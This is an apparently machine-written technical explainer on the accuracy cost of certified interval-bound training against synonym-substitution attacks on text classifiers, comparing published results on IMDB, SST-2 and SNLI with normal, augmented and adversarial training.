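# The accuracy cost of certified training against synonym substitution on IMDB, SST-2 and SNLI

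## What is being measured: clean, attacked and certified accuracy

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Neural networks do this well on ordinary text, but swapping a few words for near-synonyms can change the label they assign. Certified training is one response to this weakness. It produces a network for which one can prove, on some inputs, that no substitution from a fixed list of synonyms will change the label. A network trained this way usually makes more mistakes on unmodified text than a normally trained one, and the proofs cover fewer texts than the network classifies correctly. How large these gaps appear depends on the task, the synonyms and which of several definitions of accuracy is used.

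### The tasks

IMDB, one of three public English datasets that recur in this work, is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*. It has 25,000 clearly positive or negative reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. The reviews are long, averaging 229 words according to Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. One review in their paper contains the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". Their classifier labelled it negative with 78% confidence, then labelled it positive after they changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters".

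SST-2 consists of single sentences. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, collected human judgements of the sentiment of 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Removing the neutral sentences leaves a two-class task with 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language tasks, lists 67,000 training examples for SST-2, so two papers that report results on SST-2 may have trained on different data. In an example from *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019), a classifier labelled "the kind of pigeonhole-resisting romp that hollywood too rarely provides" as positive, but changed its label to negative when "provides" was replaced with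 "gives".

In SNLI, a model classifies the relation between two sentences. To build the dataset, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed people a photo caption (the premise) and asked them to write sentences (hypotheses) that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of the same photo. These are labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions give "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence, one about puppies chasing a stick as possibly true, and one about pets on a couch as false. The dataset has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 test pairs, and hypotheses average only about eight words. When Alzantot and colleagues changed "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line", their classifier's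 prediction changed from entailment to contradiction, although the premise described a runner striving for the finish line. In their tests the attacker may alter only the hypothesis, and later work on certified training kept that rule.

### Synonym substitution

Each word in a text has a fixed synonym set, which contains the word itself and the words that may replace it. An allowed variant of the text uses one word from each set. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) builds these sets from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input of a network. Its vectors place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart, and it takes each word's eight nearest neighbours within a distance limit. At test time, a language model also removes candidates that make the surrounding passage much less probable. The sets depend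 only on the original text, whereas in the earlier scheme of Alzantot and colleagues a word could be replaced repeatedly, each time by a neighbour of its latest replacement, and so drift away from its first meaning.

The number of variants is the product of the set sizes. Thirty-three replaceable words with eight alternatives each give 9³³, or about 3 × 10³¹. Jia and colleagues count a median of 10³¹ variants per IMDB review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A machine that classified a million variants a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to get through the median review's variants.

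A computer can try every allowed variant of a short sentence if a perturbation budget lets only a few words change at once. Huang and colleagues take their synonyms from a paraphrase database and filter them by part of speech. They count at most 49 variants of an SST sentence with one replacement, 674 with up to two and 5,136 with up to three.

Giving all synonyms the same vector would prevent synonym swaps from changing a model's prediction, but it would also erase distinctions that a sentiment classifier needs. Jia and colleagues found that, in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would share a single vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", because each word would share a vector with its neighbours, and they with theirs.

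The measures below assume that the swaps preserve the correct label, which is only roughly true. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. Some of the mismatches may be ordinary disagreement among readers, but some may come from swaps that did change the meaning. In those cases, the measures count an error against the classifier that a human reader would also make. The sets of Jia and colleagues are stricter because they rule out repeated replacement, so the 92.3% figure applies to them only loosely.

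### Four accuracies and their order

The quantity of interest is robust accuracy. Nobody can compute it on long texts, so researchers use other measures as upper or lower bounds.

| Measure | A test example counts if |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | the network classifies the unmodified text correctly |
| Attack accuracy | the network is still correct after a search for harmful variants |
| Robust accuracy | the network is correct on every allowed variant |
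| Certified accuracy | a proof shows that the network is correct on every allowed variant |

For small budgets and short texts, one can also test every variant. The resulting exhaustively verified accuracy equals robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues call it "oracle" accuracy, and they use "nominal", "adversarial" and "IBP-verified" for what the table calls clean, attack and certified accuracy.

For one network the measures always fall in this order:

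certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

An example with a valid proof is classified correctly on every variant, so it also counts towards robust accuracy. An example that is classified correctly on every variant survives any search among those variants, so robust accuracy cannot exceed attacked accuracy. Attacked accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because each synonym set contains the original word, which makes the unmodified text one of the allowed variants. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) plots robust against clean accuracy and marks the limit, where the two are equal, with a dashed line. A classifier can reach this line by answering "positive" to everything, which gives it the same score on all four measures. This is one reason not to read any of them alone.

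The order holds only if the search and the proof use the same synonym sets and the same test examples. Jia and colleagues meet this condition, running both on the same 1,000 IMDB reviews and the same 9,824 SNLI test pairs. The search is a genetic algorithm. It keeps 60 altered copies of a text, favours those that bring the network closest to a mistake, combines and alters them further, and repeats this for 40 rounds. The search took more than three hours on 1,000 reviews, while the proofs took five seconds.

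Some papers report an attack's success rate instead, which has to be converted to attacked accuracy. Alzantot and colleagues fooled their IMDB classifier on 97% of the reviews they attacked, but they attacked only reviews it had classified correctly. Its clean accuracy was 90%, so its attacked accuracy was roughly 3%.

Attack accuracy can overstate a network's robustness, because the attack may miss a variant that the network misclassifies. For example, the attack that Huang and colleagues used did not find the swap between "provides" and "gives", which they discovered only by trying every variant. The sentence therefore counts as correct in attack accuracy but as an error in exhaustively verified accuracy. Certified accuracy can understate robustness, because the proof may fail for a text even when the network is correct on every variant.

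Many words have no synonyms in the list, and a network that based its answers on those words would be easy to certify but would have learned little about robustness. Jia and colleagues therefore delete from each IMDB review every word outside the vocabulary they draw synonyms from, so they measure IMDB clean accuracy on reviews without those words.

### Interval bound propagation

The proofs come from interval bound propagation (IBP). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used it to train large image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), and others later applied it to text. IBP starts at the word vectors and works through the network one layer at a time, replacing each number with an interval that is guaranteed to contain its value for every allowed variant of the input.

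Jia and colleagues put a box around the word vectors of each synonym set at the input. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value among the set's words to the largest. In an invented example with two-number vectors, the set contains "great" at (1.0, 0.2), "superb" at (0.6, 0.8) and "fine" at (0.4, 0.4). The box then runs from 0.4 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.8 in the second. It contains all three words and many points that don't correspond to any word.

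Most layers of a simple network first apply an affine map, which multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant vector b. Here it is easiest to describe the box by its midpoint μ and its radius r, half the distance between the upper limit u and the lower limit l:

μ = (u + l) / 2,  r = (u − l) / 2

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r

l′ = μ′ − r′,  u′ = μ′ + r′

The midpoint passes through the layer like any other input. The radius is multiplied by the absolute values of the weights, because a negative weight swaps the two ends of an interval but cannot make its width negative. In the example, the midpoint is (0.7, 0.5) and the radius is 0.3 in both coordinates. For a unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.3, the new midpoint is 1.4 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the new radius is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the interval runs from −0.3 to 1.5. The three words produce 1.5, 0.1 and 0.1.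 The upper limit is therefore exact, but the lower limit is loose. It is 0.4 below the lowest value a word produces, because it comes from the corner (0.4, 0.8) of the box, where no word lies.

An activation function follows the affine map. The usual ones are monotone, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output, so it is enough to apply the function to the two ends of the interval. ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it turns the interval from −0.3 to 1.5 into the interval from 0 to 1.5. Other operations need further rules. For a product of two uncertain numbers, Jia and colleagues compute the four products of the end points and keep the smallest and the largest.

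The last layer gives one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. The proof succeeds if the lower limit of the correct class's score is above the upper limits of all the other scores, because then no variant can give another class the highest score. Gowal and colleagues make this test more precise by computing limits for the difference between two scores directly. Suppose a number h lies between 1 and 2, the correct class scores 3h and another class scores 2h. Computed separately, the limits are 3 and 6 for the correct class and 2 and 4 for the other, so the test fails because 3 is less than 4. But the difference between the scores is h, which is never below 1, so the correct class always scores higher.

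A box around every word lets all the words change at once, which is more than a perturbation budget allows. To account for the budget, Huang and colleagues start with a different shape. They take the vectors of all texts that differ from the original in one word, multiply each difference by the budget, and form the region spanned by the resulting points, which contains every variant within the budget. They pass the region's corners through the first layer and use ordinary intervals for the layers after it.

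### The training objective

Applied to a normally trained network, these rules prove almost nothing. Interval-bound training therefore puts the limits into the quantity that training minimises. Normal training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For the worst-case loss one computes the same number from the least favourable scores that the intervals permit: the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. The loss on an actual variant can never exceed it. Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two over the training examples:

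(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss

With κ = 0 this is normal training. With κ = 1 only the worst case counts, and a higher score on the unmodified text does not reduce the loss unless the limits around it also improve. Values in between set how much clean accuracy training may give up for provability. Jia and colleagues use 0.8 on IMDB and 0.5 on SNLI. Gowal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues apply κ to the ordinary loss instead, so Huang and colleagues' final value of 0.25 corresponds to 0.75 in the formula above. Computing the limits takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and Jia and colleagues report that a pass through the training data takes two to four times as long as in normal training.

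### Dividing the gap

The cost of certified training is the distance between what a user gets from a normally trained network on unmodified text and what the proof guarantees for the interval-bound-trained one. Let A0 be the clean accuracy of the normally trained network, and let A1, U1 and C1 be the clean, attack and certified accuracy of the interval-bound-trained network. Then

A0 − C1 = (A0 − A1) + (A1 − U1) + (U1 − C1)

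A0 − A1 is the accuracy lost by training with interval bounds. A1 − U1 is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly until a known attack makes it misclassify them. U1 − C1 is the share that the network still classifies correctly under that attack but that the proof does not cover. For these examples, nobody knows whether some synonym substitution would cause an error.

The total gap deliberately compares different measures, and it is not a net loss because the user gains a guarantee in exchange. A normally trained network has almost no certified accuracy (below 1% in the IMDB tests of Jia and colleagues).

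Suppose a test set has 100 reviews. A normally trained network classifies 92 of them correctly. A network trained with interval bounds gets 11 of those 92 wrong but classifies 3 of the other 8 correctly, so its total is 84. An attack breaks 10 of the 84, leaving 74, and the proof succeeds for 68. The gap between 92 and 68 is 24 reviews: 8 from the drop in clean accuracy, 10 from the attack, and 6 that the attack did not break but the proof could not certify.

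Suppose that 2 of the 6 undecided reviews have a harmful variant and the other 4 do not, so robust accuracy is 72%. A stronger attack could find the harmful variants of those 2 reviews, and tighter bounds could prove that the other 4 have none.

| | A0 − A1 | A1 − U1 | U1 − C1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first measured | 8 | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| With a stronger attack | 8 | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| With tighter limits | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
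| With both | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 |

A better attack moves examples from the undecided part to the broken part without changing the total. Tighter limits for the same network reduce the total, but only by the 4 reviews that were already robust. The 8 points lost on unmodified text are the same in every row because neither a better attack nor tighter limits change the network. Only a different training method or a different network can recover them.

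Sampling error also makes small parts hard to measure on real test sets. At an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 IMDB reviews, 0.9 on the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2 and 0.4 on the 9,824 pairs of SNLI. A one-point difference in clean accuracy between two IMDB papers that each tested on 1,000 reviews could therefore be sampling error. U1 − C1 is less affected when both are measured on the same reviews, because it is then a direct count of the undecided reviews.

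## Results on IMDB and SNLI

Jia and colleagues trained classifiers for IMDB and SNLI in three ways: normally, with data augmentation and with interval bounds. They ran the same attack and the same proof on every network. Where they report clean accuracy, interval-bound training lowered it by 8 percentage points on IMDB and by 4 on SNLI. With this training, they could prove that the network correctly classifies nearly three quarters of the test examples under every allowed substitution.

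### Networks, data and synonyms

The simplest network for IMDB is a "bag of words". It averages the vectors of all the words in a review, which discards their order, and passes the average through two more layers to compute a score. A convolutional neural network (CNN) first combines each word's vector with the vectors of nearby words, so it can respond to short phrases. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the review word by word in both directions and updates a stored state at each word. The CNN and the LSTM average their results over the review and finish with the same kind of layers as the bag of words.

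For SNLI, Jia and colleagues built a bag-of-words network that sums the word vectors of the premise and hypothesis separately, then passes both sums through three layers. They also rebuilt the existing decomposable attention design, which matches words between the two sentences before combining them. All five networks start from the same public word vectors, followed by a trainable layer.

Jia and colleagues had to take their IMDB development set from the 25,000 training reviews. They used it to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Their published code splits the reviews by film, with about 80% for training, so that no film has reviews in both parts. For SNLI they used the official split, but tested on 9,824 of the 10,000 test pairs because the code skips pairs without an agreed label.

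The synonym sets are those described earlier, with up to eight neighbours per word. At test time, Jia and colleagues filter them with a language model. They compute the log probability of the passage from six words before the replaced word to six words after it, and drop any candidate that lowers this value by more than 5. If the logarithm is natural, a drop of 5 makes the passage about 150 times less probable. They train the network against all the neighbours, including those the filter would remove, because they wanted robustness to a wide range of substitutions, not only those that pass one language model's filter.

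For data augmentation, they added four variants of each training text, choosing every word at random from its synonym set, and then trained in the normal way. They left out adversarial training because it would have required a slow search for harmful variants at every training step.

The three kinds of training had different stopping criteria. Normal training kept the version of the network with the highest clean accuracy on the development set. Data augmentation used accuracy on a development set that also contained random variants, and interval-bound training used certified accuracy. The clean accuracy of the interval-bound-trained networks is therefore not the highest the method could have reached.

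Jia and colleagues ran the genetic attack for 40 rounds and let it replace every word that had a synonym. Alzantot and colleagues had stopped after 20 rounds and had counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 20% of the words in a review or 25% of those in a hypothesis.

### Attack and certified accuracy

Each cell of the table gives accuracy under attack followed by certified accuracy, both in percent. Jia and colleagues measured them on 1,000 IMDB reviews and 9,824 SNLI pairs.

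| Task and network | Normal training | Data augmentation | Interval-bound training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, decomposable attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

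Interval-bound training gave the highest accuracy under attack for every network, and it was the only method that gave more than a few points of certified accuracy. On IMDB the CNN did best and the LSTM worst. With interval-bound training, the CNN had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy under attack of 75.0%, so its true robust accuracy on the 1,000 reviews lies between those figures.

On these IMDB reviews, the CNN's robust accuracy is between 0.3% and 35.2% with data augmentation and at least 74.2% with interval-bound training. These ranges are far apart, so a better attack or a better proof could not change which CNN is more robust. The same holds on SNLI, by a much smaller margin. Decomposable attention has a certified accuracy of 72.4% with interval-bound training, while its robust accuracy with data augmentation is at most 70.8%.

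The abstract of Jia and colleagues' paper exists in two versions, with different figures for the two IMDB baselines. The version in the published paper gives accuracies under attack of 8% for normal training and 35% for data augmentation, which match the table. The version in the ACL Anthology, the conference's online archive, gives 12% and 41%. The published paper's figures are the better ones to use because its detailed results support them.

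### Dividing the gap between clean and certified accuracy

Jia and colleagues report clean accuracy before and after interval-bound training for one network per task, which is enough to split the accuracy cost into the three parts defined earlier.

| | IMDB, CNN | SNLI, bag of words |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, normal training (A0) | 89 | 83 |
| Clean accuracy, interval-bound training (A1) | 81 | 79 |
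| Attack accuracy, interval-bound training (U1) | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Certified accuracy, interval-bound training (C1) | 74.2 | 72.7 |
| Lost on unmodified text (A0 − A1) | 8 | 4 |
| Lost to the attack (A1 − U1) | 6 | 4 |
| Neither broken nor proved (U1 − C1) | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Total (A0 − C1) | 14.8 | 10.3 |

More than half of the IMDB gap is accuracy lost on unmodified reviews, and most of the rest consists of reviews for which the attack found a variant that the network misclassifies. A more precise proof for the same network could recover at most 0.8 points on IMDB and 2.3 on SNLI. Imprecise bounds may also have led training to a worse network, but these figures do not measure that effect.

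The first two parts are less exact than the third. Jia and colleagues round clean accuracy to whole percentages, so the 8 points on IMDB could be from 7 to 9, and the 4 points on SNLI from 3 to 5. They also do not say which examples they used to measure clean accuracy. If they used all 25,000 IMDB test reviews for clean accuracy but only 1,000 for accuracy under attack, then the 6 points lost to the attack include any difference in clean accuracy between the two samples, which could easily be a point or more.

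As a rough check, the instructions for Jia and colleagues' code list the results that a user should get for the same CNN on the development set. Clean accuracy is about 88% with normal training and 81% with interval-bound training. On 1,000 of these reviews, the network trained with interval bounds should reach about 80% clean accuracy, 73% accuracy under attack and 72.5% certified accuracy. The three parts are then about 7 points between the two clean accuracies, 7 points between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and 0.5 points between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, which is close to the division on the test set.

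The accuracy losses on text are moderate compared with those on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs that Jia and colleagues use for comparison. The best robust classifier at the time had a clean accuracy of 85% on CIFAR-10, while comparable normally trained classifiers exceeded 96%.

Whether the accuracy loss is worth accepting depends on how often someone tampers with the text. With no attacks, the normally trained CNN classifies 89% of reviews correctly and the interval-bound-trained CNN 81%. When every review is attacked, the figures are 7.9% and 75.0%. If attacks are as effective as this one, the two networks make equally many mistakes when about 11% of reviews are attacked, and the interval-bound-trained network is more accurate above that share. The same calculation for the SNLI bag of words gives about 10%. It counts only mistakes and puts no value on the proof itself.

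### Why data augmentation nearly keeps up on SNLI

With data augmentation, the decomposable attention network's accuracy under attack on SNLI is only 2.9 points lower than with interval-bound training. For the CNN on IMDB, the difference is 39.8 points. Most of this contrast probably comes from text length. An SNLI hypothesis has eight or nine words, only some of which have synonyms, whereas a review can have hundreds of words. Alzantot and colleagues also gave length as the reason their attack succeeded on 70% of SNLI examples but 97% of IMDB reviews.

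Text length strongly affects how often random variants include the worst case. Suppose, as an invented example, that each replaceable word has two forms, one that moves the network's score a step towards the correct label and one that moves it a step away. In a hypothesis with four such words, a random variant has a 1 in 16 chance of containing all four harmful forms. Four random variants have a 23% chance of including this worst case at least once, so it appears often over many training examples. In a review with 33 such words, the chance that a random variant is the worst case is about 1 in 8.6 billion.

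Random variants of long texts also change the score only a little, because helpful and harmful forms mostly cancel out. A random variant of the 33-word example typically moves the score by about six steps in either direction, while an attacker who always picks the harmful form moves it by 33. Training on random variants thus prepares the network only for small shifts.

The results for the augmented CNN fit this account. According to Jia and colleagues' instructions, it should reach about 85% accuracy on unmodified development reviews and 84% when random variants are included. Random substitution therefore hardly affects it, but the genetic attack lowered its accuracy on the test reviews to 35.2%. Data augmentation also reduces accuracy on unmodified reviews by about 3 points, compared with 88% for the normally trained CNN.

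On SNLI, data augmentation does well only when robustness is measured by the attack. For the augmented decomposable attention network, the proof covers only 1.4% of the pairs. For another 69.4%, the attack found no harmful variant, but one may exist. Many hypotheses are short enough to check every variant, since four replaceable words with eight alternatives each give 6,561 variants. Jia and colleagues' code includes an exhaustive search for short sentences, but their published results use only the genetic attack.

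### How the filter and the vocabulary affect the figures

The language-model filter raises certified accuracy without any change to the network, because it leaves fewer variants for the proof to cover. In their instructions, Jia and colleagues report that the interval-bound-trained CNN has a certified accuracy of about 66% on the development set without the filter, and 72.5% on 1,000 of those reviews with it. Part of the 6.5-point difference may come from the smaller sample, but sampling error at this size is only about 1.4 points. Anyone comparing the 74.2% on the test set with another paper's result therefore has to check whether that paper used the filter.

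The filter may also make the loss of clean accuracy look large for the guarantee being tested, because the network was trained to withstand all the neighbours of each word but tested on only some of them. A network trained only on the filtered sets might lose less accuracy, but it would also protect against fewer substitutions.

Restricting the vocabulary could instead make the accuracy loss look too small. Jia and colleagues delete all words outside their 50,000-word list from the IMDB reviews to remove the incentive for models to rely on words that attackers are not allowed to change.

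The code of Jia and colleagues applies the deletion with every training method, including normal training. The 89% is therefore the accuracy of a network that was never given names, rare words or anything else missing from the list. A normally trained classifier that can use all the words might do better, and the gap between its accuracy and the certified 74.2% would then be larger than 14.8 points. Jia and colleagues report no accuracy for a network given the complete reviews.

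The deletion does not remove the incentive entirely. Jia and colleagues report in their analysis of the synonym sets that 24,389 of the 50,000 words on the list have no neighbours either. These words stay in the reviews and no attacker may change them, so a network can still gain certified accuracy by giving them more weight. On SNLI, the code deletes only words for which it has no word vector, and the network can also rely on the premise, which always stays intact.

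### The trade-off between clean and attack accuracy

The drops in IMDB accuracy described so far come from training with a weight κ of 0.8 on the worst-case loss. Jia and colleagues also trained the IMDB CNN with final values of κ from 0.01 to 1, and varied the number of random variants per review from 1 to 64 for data augmentation. They plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack on 1,000 development reviews and, for each method, connected the settings that no other setting beat on both measures.

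They used attack accuracy for this comparison because certified accuracy would have been close to zero for every augmented network, however robust it was.

Training on more random variants made the network somewhat more robust, but even 64 per review left its attack accuracy far below that of interval-bound training. This would be expected if the difficulty lies in the number of combinations, since a typical review has 10³¹ variants and 64 samples cover hardly more of them than 4 do. With interval-bound training, Jia and colleagues lost some clean accuracy but gained much more attack accuracy.

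The loss of 8 points therefore depends partly on the chosen weight. A user who expects few attacks could pick a lower weight and keep more clean accuracy. However, small differences along the curve are not very reliable, because each setting was tested on 1,000 reviews and the curve connects only the best settings, which favours those that scored well on this sample by chance.

### Which errors remain

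Jia and colleagues also looked at robustness errors, their term for development reviews that a CNN classified correctly until the attack changed them. These errors are the part lost to the attack in the division above.

After interval-bound training, most of these errors were on reviews the network was already unsure about. It had given the correct label a probability above 70% on the unmodified review in only 14% of them, compared with 92% for the normally trained CNN and 87% for the augmented one. The attack therefore regularly overturned confident predictions by those two CNNs. Knowing the share of all predictions above 70% would make this difference easier to interpret, since training on the worst case may make a network less confident on every review.

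The number of changed words also differed between errors. The normally trained CNN labelled a review with the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but switched to positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Other errors took many changes. In one review the attack replaced 15 words, including three that turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky".

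Interval-bound training almost eliminated errors that the attack could cause only by changing many words. The attack either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed. Data augmentation did not remove these errors, as expected, because it samples so few of the possible combinations of substitutions.

Some of the substitutions are poor synonyms. Jia and colleagues print randomly chosen examples of successful attacks. In one, "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie" becomes "Jim Carrey stars in this handsome movie", and later in the same review "incredible" becomes "unthinkable" and "till" becomes "unless". In other reviews, "worst" becomes "toughest" and "bad" becomes "wicked". A reader can usually still guess the sentiment from the rest of the review, but the replacements are often less informative about the film than the originals or mean something different.

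This also matters for clean accuracy. Saying that an actor "shines" is evidence of a positive review, but saying that he "stars" is not. If the network must give the same label for both words, it cannot make full use of the evidence in "shines". Part of the 8 points may therefore be due to the synonym sets, and a better training method could not recover that part without changing the sets. Training with stricter sets would have shown how large this part is, but Jia and colleagues did not do so.

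### Computing time

Interval-bound training takes two to four times as long as normal training per pass through the training data, and it also needs more passes. The commands that Jia and colleagues supply for the IMDB CNN specify 10 passes for normal training and 60 for interval-bound training. Together, these figures imply 12 to 24 times as much training time. Data augmentation also runs for 60 passes, and with four added variants per review, each pass covers five times as many texts, which makes about 30 times the work of normal training.

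During development, Jia and colleagues compared training schedules by certified accuracy alone because the proof takes seconds, while the attack takes hours.

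## Comparison with adversarially trained models

Jia and colleagues compared interval-bound training with normal training and data augmentation, neither of which prepares a network well for deliberate attacks on long texts. In adversarial training, an attack searches for harmful substitutions at each training step, and the network learns to classify the altered text correctly. This is a more demanding baseline because it also targets the worst case but does not require the network to keep computed bounds narrow. Its results on long texts are harder to interpret because attack accuracy is the only useful measure available. On short sentences with a small perturbation budget, one can compute the exact robust accuracy.

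### How a region encodes a budget

Huang and colleagues made this comparison on SST-2 with a budget of three synonym swaps per sentence. To encode the budget they use the region described earlier, which they build from single swaps. Let x be one long vector that holds all the word vectors of the sentence in order, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the vectors of the sentences that differ from it in one word. For a budget δ, the corners of the region are

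z₀ = x and zₘ = x + δ(pₘ − x)

The region, called a simplex, consists of all weighted averages of these corners.

To see why every variant within the budget lies inside, suppose δ is 3 and a variant uses two swaps, a and b. They change different parts of the long vector, so their effects add up:

x + (pₐ − x) + (p_b − x) = ⅓z₀ + ⅓zₐ + ⅓z_b

The weights on the right are positive and sum to 1, so the variant is a weighted average of corners. With three swaps, each of the three swapped corners gets a weight of ⅓ and x gets none. The number of corners grows only with the number of single swaps, at most 49 per sentence, whereas a sentence can have up to 5,136 variants.

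A first-layer unit always reaches its highest value over the region at a corner, so its upper limit is its original value plus three times the largest increase from any single swap. In an invented example, a unit's input contains ten replaceable words. The most effective swaps raise the unit's value by 0.5 for one word, 0.3 for another, 0.2 for a third and 0.1 for each of the other seven. Three swaps can raise the value by at most 1.0, but the upper limit allows an increase of 1.5 over the region and 1.7 over the box.

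The region has less of an advantage in the network that Huang and colleagues used. Each first-layer unit sees only five neighbouring words, and if only one of them has synonyms, the region triples the effect of swapping it, while the box counts that effect once. From the second layer on, the intervals vary independently, so the limits for different parts of the sentence can each allow for all three swaps. Training with these limits therefore guards against more than three swaps, which may explain some of the loss in clean accuracy.

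### Exact robustness on SST-2

The network has one convolutional layer, an average over the sentence and a linear output layer. It uses standard word vectors that stay fixed, though Huang and colleagues also tried vectors that place synonyms closer together. For adversarial training they used HotFlip, an attack that uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which replacement would increase the loss most. They weighted the losses on the original and attacked sentences equally. For data augmentation they used a random variant of the sentence instead of the attacked one.

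They repeated the experiment with a similar network that reads characters, allowing the attacker up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. Each cell of the table gives clean, attack and exhaustively verified accuracy, in percent.

| Training | Synonym swaps | Character swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 |
| Adversarial | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 |
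| Data augmentation | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 |
| Interval-bound | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 |

Adversarial training raised exact robustness to synonym swaps by 4.8 points over normal training without any loss of clean accuracy. Interval-bound training added another 1.9 points of exact robustness, but its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower than that of adversarial training. On the 1,821 test sentences, interval-bound training made about 60 more mistakes than adversarial training on unmodified text and about 35 fewer under the worst attack.

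Interval-bound training leads to fewer mistakes than adversarial training only if attacks are very common. If an attacker who can try every variant targets a share p of the sentences, the two networks make equally many mistakes when 3.3(1 − p) = 1.9p, so p is about 63%. Interval-bound and normal training lead to equally many mistakes when p is 32%.

The gain of 1.9 points is also uncertain. The standard error of a difference between two such figures is about 1.4 points, or somewhat less if the two networks tend to fail on the same sentences. The loss of 3.3 points is larger relative to its standard error, so it is better established than the gain.

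The two networks differ by only 0.4 points under HotFlip, so testing with that attack alone would have missed most of the benefit. HotFlip missed harmful variants for 2.2% of the sentences with the adversarially trained network and for 0.7% with the interval-bound-trained one, probably because the first network had trained against HotFlip and learned to resist the kinds of swaps it finds. In one case that HotFlip missed, a classifier changed its label from negative to positive when "fails loudly in execution" became "fails aloud in execution".

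Checking every variant also proves the adversarially trained network robust on 74.6% of the sentences. Interval bounds are much faster to compute, and Huang and colleagues found exhaustive checking impractical for budgets of six or more synonym swaps. But exhaustive checking is practical for short texts and small budgets, and in those cases there is little reason to accept the lower clean accuracy of interval-bound training.

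### Character swaps

The result is very different for character swaps. Under HotFlip, the adversarially trained network looks slightly more robust than the interval-bound-trained network, at 74.9% against 73.1%. Exhaustive checking lowers the adversarially trained network's score to 25.8%, while the interval-bound-trained network stays at 73.1%. The interval-bound-trained network has 4.8 points lower clean accuracy but 47.3 points higher exact robustness, and it makes fewer mistakes overall once about 9% of sentences are under attack.

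Huang and colleagues relate the gap between attack accuracy and exact robustness to the number of variants. With three character swaps, a sentence can have 1,436,026 variants, so HotFlip is much more likely to miss a harmful one. Their experiment on AG News, a dataset of news articles in four topics, fits this pattern. Two character swaps allow up to 260,282 variants, and exhaustive checking lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 85.5% to 81.6%. The interval-bound-trained network has an exact robustness of 87.1%, but its clean accuracy is 2.9 points lower.

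Three cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and typos differ from synonyms in more than the number of variants they produce. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution on IMDB, where the median review has 10³¹ variants.

### Two methods of adversarial training for longer texts

Two groups found ways to produce harmful examples fast enough for adversarial training on long texts.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, search among word vectors instead of words. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in its synonym set:

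v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Tv_T, with all w ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T = 1

In the earlier example with "great" at (1.0, 0.2), "superb" at (0.6, 0.8) and "fine" at (0.4, 0.4), these averages fill the triangle between the three words. The triangle covers 39% of the box's area and leaves out the corner (0.4, 0.8), which had made the lower limit loose. For real word vectors projected onto two dimensions, Dong and colleagues found that the corresponding share was 29.2% on average.

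At each training step, ASCC takes ten gradient steps to adjust the synonym weights so that the network's prediction changes as much as possible. A penalty pushes each word's weights towards a single synonym, which keeps the result close to a real text. The network then learns to classify the original text correctly and to give similar probabilities for the altered one. Ten steps may not reach the worst point in the region, so the method gives no proof of robustness.

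The results with and without the penalty also weakly suggest that training against points where no word lies lowers clean accuracy. The IMDB CNN had a clean accuracy of 80.6% without the penalty, compared with 82.2% at the best setting. But a stronger penalty gave 81.2%, so differences of this size could be chance.

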